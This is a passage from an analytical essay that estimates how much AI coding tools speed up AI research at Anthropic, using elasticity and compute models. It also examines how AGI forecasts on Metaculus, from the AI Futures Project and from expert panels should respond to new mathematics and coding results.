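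These figures assume that researchers keep dividing their time as before. Kwa assumes instead that they move their time to wherever it does most good. If *g* is the speedup per hour of coding, output then rises by a factor of

*U* = (½*g*^(*σ*−1) + ½)^(1/(*σ*−1)).

| Elasticity | Coding 10× faster, same hours | Coding 10× faster, hours moved | Coding 100× faster, same hours | Coding 100× faster, hours moved |
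|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 30.3 | 50.5 |

At an elasticity of exactly 1, both formulas reduce to the square root of the speedup.

Premise 4 is about further gains, so it depends on how much the second tenfold improvement adds to the first. At an elasticity of 0.5, it adds 9% if the hours stay the same and 43% if researchers can move them. Even infinitely fast coding would at most double output in the first case and quadruple it in the second. At an elasticity of 2, the second improvement multiplies output by another seven to nine times.

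#### Estimating the elasticity from Anthropic's code

Kwa uses the eightfold increase in Anthropic's code to narrow down the possibilities. Suppose that coding and other research work could not replace each other at all, and that each took half of a researcher's time. Once coding was nearly instant, researchers would spend all their time on the other work. They could do twice as much of it, which would require only twice as much code, so there would be no point in writing eight times as much.

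An elasticity of 0.3 is possible in principle, but it would require AI to make coding about 114 times faster and staff to now spend only 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa finds implausible. An elasticity of 0.5 would require coding to be 23 times faster and take up 17% of staff time, and he treats this elasticity as roughly the lower limit. A severe bottleneck between coding and other research work is therefore unlikely, provided that the extra code is useful and researchers divide their time sensibly.

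Kwa's estimate of the total gain hardly depends on the elasticity, rising from 2.75 at an elasticity of 0.5 to 2.83 at 1 and 2.91 at 2. A low elasticity limits the gain from faster coding, but given how much code was produced, it also implies that the hidden speedup was enormous, and the two effects nearly cancel out. When Kwa assumes that AI helps less with the most important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. His central guess is that coding tools alone make an Anthropic researcher about 2.5 times as productive. He stresses that this is his own view and that some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

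The amount of code may overstate the gain, because AI may use more lines to do the same thing. If it uses 1.83 times as many, a figure that Kwa takes from METR's trial and calls sketchy, the gain falls to about 2. People also ask AI for programs they would never have bothered to write. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. Tom Cunningham calls these "Cadillac tasks", comparing them to luxuries that people buy only once the price has fallen.

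Data from other programmers suggest that extra code can be worth much less than it appears. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to an MIT Sloan article of September 2026. If activity is multiplied by 2.8 and releases by 1.3, releases grow roughly as activity to the power of 0.25, whereas Kwa's simplest model uses a power of 0.5. With the lower power, Anthropic's eightfold increase in code would make researchers about 1.7 times as productive instead of 2.8. The comparison is crude because 180% is the top of a range and a software release is not a research result. But it shows that the estimate depends heavily on what the extra code is for.

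### Computing as a limit

AI researchers also need computers for their experiments, and better coding doesn't directly supply more. Kwa cites a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of AI research grows as (gain in researchers' output)^0.55 × (growth in computing)^0.45. By this formula, researchers who are 2.5 times as productive make research as a whole only 1.7 times as fast. To double its speed, they would have to be about 3.5 times as productive. Kwa's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its progress.

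Computing power is also tripling every year, which by the same formula multiplies the total input to research by 1.6. One year of this growth contributes about as much as all the help from coding tools in Kwa's central estimate. A forecaster who attributed all of a year's acceleration to better coding models would therefore greatly overestimate their effect.

Greenblatt's formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing, but the true value is very uncertain. In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first model gave about 2.6, which means labour could easily replace computing. Their second model accounted for frontier experiments needing more computing as the best models grow, and it gave around zero, which means labour could barely replace computing at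 all. A huge supply of automated researchers would speed up progress enormously if the first estimate is right, but a shortage of computing would hold most of them back if the second is.

OpenAI's experience in August is a small piece of evidence that computing power is scarce. New security rules restricted where researchers could run Astra, and within a week the number of processors allocated to reinforcement learning with models in Astra's class fell by 59.2%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments to run. OpenAI concludes that computing power stays valuable and flexible under such restrictions.

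However, if a model rewrites training software to run twice as fast, the company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Anthropic's 52-fold speedup is an example, although the company warns against reading it as the speedup for real training runs. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, and the software behind a leading model presumably leaves much less.

### Would automating ordinary work matter more?

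Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that research and development accounts for less economic growth than people tend to assume. Growth also comes from things like more machinery and equipment, and most people work outside research. An AI that could do a large share of ordinary jobs would therefore raise output more than one that only did research.

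They also argue that research takes more than abstract reasoning. A medical scientist has to run equipment, coordinate with colleagues and deal with unexpected problems. By the time AI could do all of that, it could probably do most other jobs too. On this view, AI would gain broad abilities before it could fully automate research, so it is a mistake to expect a narrow AI researcher to produce those abilities.

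Unlike the first argument, premise 4 isn't about economic value. AI research employs very few people, but it determines what every later model can do. A discovery that let models learn from experience might add little to the economy in its first month and still remove the largest gap between current models and AGI.

The second argument is more relevant, though it is stronger for medicine than for AI. AI researchers do most of their work on computers, and much of it is writing code and running experiments, which models already do well. METR's criticism of Anthropic also implies that a company could speed up a great deal while people still did the parts that models can't. Erdil and Barnett's argument is much stronger against the idea that AI will soon improve itself without people than against the idea that better coding helps people improve AI.

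### Are the missing research skills among the lagging abilities?

The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues misjudged when their work was good enough, had little sense of how much time and money they had left, and lost track of instructions over several days. Very similar weaknesses keep models from doing other long jobs. DeepMind's list of faculties includes metacognition, planning and memory, and Ethan Mollick's agents also kept following a bad process until he intervened. Doing AI research without people therefore seems to require many of the abilities that this research is supposed to give models.

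This weakens only the most ambitious form of the objection from means. A model with poor judgment can still help build one with better judgment if people decide what to try. Anthropic argues this in reply to the claim that choosing problems matters most. Breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never acquired good research taste, each researcher could direct far more of this work than before.

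Anthropic also sees signs that models' judgment is improving. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, took a step that led the session off course. Various models then proposed a next step from the same point, and another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It preferred the proposals from the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases and those from Mythos Preview in 64%.

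The test favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments at which the researcher's choice had room for improvement. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong move, the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. If these rates hold generally, Mythos Preview would win more than half of all decisions only if people's choices had room for improvement in about two thirds of them. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence of progress, since all the models faced the same moments, but it doesn't show that a model could run the research.

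AI reviewers might also help improve models' judgment. A reviewer that could reliably recognise good research would give developers something to train models on, as a proof checker does in mathematics. In the self-reviews that Kirgis and colleagues recorded, the AI reviewers rejected every draft, and the original authors agreed with the final verdicts. But both papers were bad, so the results don't show whether the reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected anything.

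How much this helps depends on which domain lags. Models quickly got better at reading clocks and operating computers once developers worked on those skills, and faster coding should speed up that kind of work. Lasting learning is a harder case. Khoja and Hiscott think it needs a breakthrough, and the agents did badly at judging which unfamiliar ideas deserve a serious attempt. Faster coding would let researchers test more ideas, but some tests would still be slow. Finding out whether a model does a job better in its third month than in its first may require letting it work for three months.

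Premise 4 is therefore too strong a claim about coding. Coding tools very probably already speed up the work of building later models, and some of that work goes into domains that lag. The value of further gains in coding is much less certain, because it depends on how far coding can replace judgment and computing power. Estimates of how easily it can replace computing power range from hardly at all to very easily. There is so far little evidence that mathematics beyond expert level has a comparable effect.

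## What forecasters should infer from new mathematics and coding results

How much a new proof or a better coding score should change an AGI forecast depends largely on which event it predicts. Some forecasters predict when one system will pass a fixed list of tests. Others predict when AI will take over programming at an AI company, and estimate later progress from there. A record on a coding test may justify an earlier date for that takeover without changing the date for passing every test on the list.

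### Metaculus and the slowest part

Metaculus, a site that combines forecasts from its users, has two long-running questions about AGI. A user called Anthony opened the easier one in January 2020. It asks when developers will announce a "weakly general" AI. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, which has the question's earlier title, lists four criteria that a single system must meet:

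- It reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges chat by text and try to tell the program from a person.
- It scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that common sense can resolve.
- It matches the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. It works from images of the pages, and its training data include fewer than ten SAT exams.
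- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The harder question drops the word "weakly". A copy on the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, gives its criteria:

- The system passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges do their best to expose it.
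- With suitable robot hardware and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent.
- It scores at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large collection of exam questions that Hendrycks and others compiled.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, with one attempt at each.

In both cases the system must be unified enough to explain an exam answer or describe what it is doing during the game or the assembly. This requirement rules out a bundle of four specialised programs.

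Neither list includes research mathematics, so a proof of a famous conjecture meets none of the criteria. The date for each question is the date on which a system first meets the last criterion. If *d*₁ to *d*₄ are the dates for the four parts, the answer is max(*d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃, *d*₄). Here is an example for the harder question, with invented dates:

| Part | Original forecast | Three earliest parts come two years sooner | Only the model car comes two years sooner |
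|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 2025 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Programming | 2026 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Conversation | 2028 | 2026 | 2028 |
| Model car | 2032 | 2032 | 2030 |
| **All four** | **2032** | **2032** | **2030** |

The date depends on whichever of the four parts is achieved last, so faster progress on the other three doesn't change it. Faster progress on the last part brings the date forward only until another part becomes the last. If a robot could build the car in 2026, the date would be 2028, because conversation would then come last.

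The easy criteria still affect the forecast slightly because meeting them isn't certain. Suppose the four criteria have independent chances of 99%, 98%, 80% and 60% of being met by the end of 2030. The chance of meeting all four is the product, about 47%. Making the first two certain raises it only to 48%, while raising the chance for the model car from 60% to 70% raises it to 54%. But independence is a poor assumption. If better coding helps engineers build better robots, good coding results should also raise the model car estimate, and that indirect effect could be much larger than the direct one.

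The slowest part may also have little to do with ability. Two problems would remain even with better mathematics. First, a judge can expose most commercial chatbots by asking for something they were trained to refuse, so somebody would have to build a model to pass as human. Second, developers have no strong reason to keep old SAT exams out of the training data, and outsiders can't inspect that data to check whether a model stayed within the limit of ten.

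#### How the medians moved

The community's median is the date that its combined forecast considers as likely to be too early as too late.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| End of August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| End of October 2025 | October 2027 | – |
| Late July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Late October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

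Both medians moved sharply earlier between July and October 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and published its 722 manuscripts. Mathematics should not get all the credit for the shift, because Astra also mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in those months.

In February 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for general AI was April 2030. Over the next 20 months, models went from contest problems to open conjectures, and the median moved seven months later. This is roughly what one would expect if forecasters thought that mathematics was not what held AGI back. But the number of forecasters also grew from about 1,500 to 1,900, and some of them may rarely update. The shift is also small compared with the range of the latest forecast, whose middle half runs from March 2028 to October 2036.

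In late October 2026, the lower quartile of the forecast for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. The question's rules allow this because the answer is the day someone first publicly described a system that judges later accept. Some forecasters may therefore believe that a qualifying system already exists, while others may not have updated their old predictions.

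FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor* (2026) compared individual researchers' published forecasts of when AI will do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most forecasters who updated during 2025 moved their dates later, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved theirs earlier. FutureSearch connects the more recent shift with rapid progress at Anthropic, the company best known for its coding models. It also notes that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next update. Anyone who is sure that the next coding record will shorten their timeline should therefore shorten it now.

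### Forecasts in which coding comes first

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, gives coding a much larger role. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, which a leading AI company has when it would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Later milestones include a system that can replace the company's researchers, and then one at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to Todd's preferred definition of AGI.

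In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) base their dates for the Automated Coder on three anchors. Their favorite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The other two are the revenue of AI companies and METR's time horizon for software tasks. The weakness of the time horizon is that nobody knows what horizon would correspond to replacing a company's engineers, or whether any finite one would.

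An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simplest version of their model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If *u* is the uplift today, *U* the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide and *D* the doubling time, the wait is

*D* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a final uplift of 20. Reaching that final uplift would take log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings, which is 21 months, or until May 2028.

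The result depends heavily on the starting uplift, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2 but probably missed some of the programmers who benefit most. Starting from 1.04 would delay the date to the spring of 2030. The doubling time is at least as uncertain, since it comes mainly from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. Lifland and colleagues point out that the growth is still fast if employees exaggerate by a constant amount, but that the exaggeration could also have grown.

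The authors combined the three anchors with their own judgment:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Between the end of 2025 and spring 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

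The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research. METR estimated that scores for the company's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a system that can replace an AI company's researchers in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slows down, and put the chance of an AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. A system that can replace researchers can presumably replace programmers too, so Lifland and Halstead's August forecasts for replacing programmers look out of date.

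They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors. Their simpler methods also give dates about a year apart, from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. Although OpenAI had released its mathematical manuscripts a month earlier, they say METR's report on the speed of research did the most to change their minds.

A forecaster can accept the earlier steps of this argument and still doubt the last one. In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one reader expected automated coding slightly sooner than Lifland did, but AI that matches top experts at everything slightly later. Todd gave about a 25% chance that AI will automate AI research before 2029, and thought fully general AI could follow soon after.

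### Forecasts that require breadth

In October 2025, Adam Khoja forecast a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring at least 95% on the ten-domain definition by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He has since reaffirmed the forecast, and in a note on a later copy of his article with Hiscott, he writes that the latest models have made him more confident.

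Each domain is worth 10 points, so a model that scores 95 must get at least 5 in long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 got 0, however well it does in mathematics. Khoja's 50% forecast therefore implies at least a 50% chance that a model reaches that level in memory storage by the end of 2028.

A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute is much more cautious. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050.

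Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 may come from the institute's definition, which requires AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. There are hundreds of these. A model that could replace every mathematician and programmer still wouldn't meet the definition until it had mastered the hardest of the others, perhaps one that depends on years of experience with particular clients. The panel also answered in April and May 2026, before Astra and before METR's report on Anthropic.

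### How much a result should move a forecast

A result is evidence for a forecast only if it was more likely in a world where the forecast is true. Let *p* be the probability that AGI is near, *a* the chance of seeing the result if it is, and *b* the chance of seeing the result if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives the new probability after the result arrives:

*p*′ = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI is near. Another mathematics record within a year has a 90% chance if AGI is near and an 80% chance if it isn't, because mathematics is improving quickly either way. A convincing demonstration that a model learns a job over several months is less likely in both cases, with a 50% chance if AGI is near and a 15% chance if it isn't.

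| Result | Chance if AGI is near | Chance if it isn't | Forecast if the result comes | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another mathematics record | 90% | 80% | 33% | 18% |
| Lasting learning on the job | 50% | 15% | 59% | 20% |

The mathematics record adds about 3 points and the learning result about 29. The important number is the ratio of the two chances, which is 1.125 for mathematics and 3.3 for learning. It would take about ten independent mathematics results like this one to equal one learning result. The hundreds of problems in OpenAI's October release aren't independent, because they came from one model and share whatever made it good at mathematics.

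When forecasters already expect a new mathematics record, its arrival is only weak evidence, but a year without one is strong evidence and should lower the forecast to 18% (last column). Progress in mathematics is therefore still worth tracking, even when good results would barely change the forecast.

Good results can also be disappointing. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (August 2025) calculated that METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024. Progress in coding had sped up, but he had thought a much bigger jump was plausible, perhaps to a horizon of eight hours by that summer. When the jump didn't come, he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028.

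#### Results that deserve a larger update

A mathematics result deserves more weight if it came much earlier than expected, but surprise alone doesn't justify raising the forecast for AGI. Suppose a result had a 30% chance of arriving this year if AGI is near and a 15% chance if it isn't. A forecaster who gave near-term AGI a 30% chance would raise that to 46% when the result arrived. If the result's chance were 15% either way, it would still be surprising, but it would show only that mathematics was easier for machines than people had thought, and the forecast would stay at 30%.

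Forecasters should also consider how a model achieved a new result in mathematics or coding. If the same techniques, with little extra engineering, also improved the model's medical advice or its reading of everyday scenes, forecasters should treat the result as evidence of progress in all of those domains.

A result can also shorten research time. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will automate coding by 2028, and thinks AGI by 2030 is 60% likely if that happens and 20% likely otherwise. The overall chance of AGI by 2030 is

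0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40%.

If a forecaster puts the chance of AGI at 60% with automation and 20% without it, a coding result that raises the chance of automation from 50% to 60% raises the overall chance of AGI from 40% to 44%. Each percentage point added to the chance of automation adds 0.4 points to the chance of AGI, because the chance of AGI is 40 points higher with automation than without it. A forecaster who believes that computing power or judgment will hold research back should make that difference small. A new theorem usually changes none of these numbers, but an algorithm that halves the cost of training might.

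### Did forecasters underestimate AGI, or only the benchmarks?

People often cite failed predictions about benchmarks as a reason to expect AGI sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checks the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans.

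| What they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

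These forecasters overestimated progress in software and did not underestimate it in mathematics. The faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified may explain part of the software overestimate. Their large underestimates were for cybersecurity, computer use and revenue. Revenue is the most relevant of these to OpenAI's definition of AGI, because customers pay for work they find useful. But revenue can also grow when more people buy the same limited help.

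People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the next year's benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected it later, so accuracy on those scores did little to show who was right about AGI. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree on every benchmark and disagree by decades about AGI if only one of them thinks benchmarks measure progress toward it. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree in this way, with Erdil expecting AGI to take much longer.

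Sometimes a forecast is clearly wrong about only one domain. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes software tasks whose results are easy to check. The author had expected models' time horizon on these tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but it turned out to be about 20 times as long. On ordinary work inside AI companies, the horizon was only a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. These figures imply that the horizon was 40 to 60 times as long on the easy-to-check tasks as on ordinary work. Anyone who assumed that models had exceeded expectations by as much on all work would have greatly overestimated what they could do. The author concluded that AI was progressing faster in general, but by much less than the factor of 20 might suggest.

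The underestimate of research speed is harder to dismiss. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this figure mainly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres, and that the speedup from AI assistance was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. By November, METR's findings implied that AI was speeding up progress as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected research to go only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast that year.

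This error matters for AGI because faster research can eventually improve AI performance in any domain. But METR's figure of 1.9 is the growth rate of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and mathematics and coding make up a large part of the original index. If Anthropic's version has a similar mix, some of the measured acceleration may come from faster progress in the two fields where models were already strongest. Rapid gains on the Remote Labor Index suggest that progress extends beyond those fields. There is no comparable evidence yet for lasting learning, so a forecaster who thinks lasting learning is the slowest part of reaching AGI should update less on METR's report than the AI Futures Project did.
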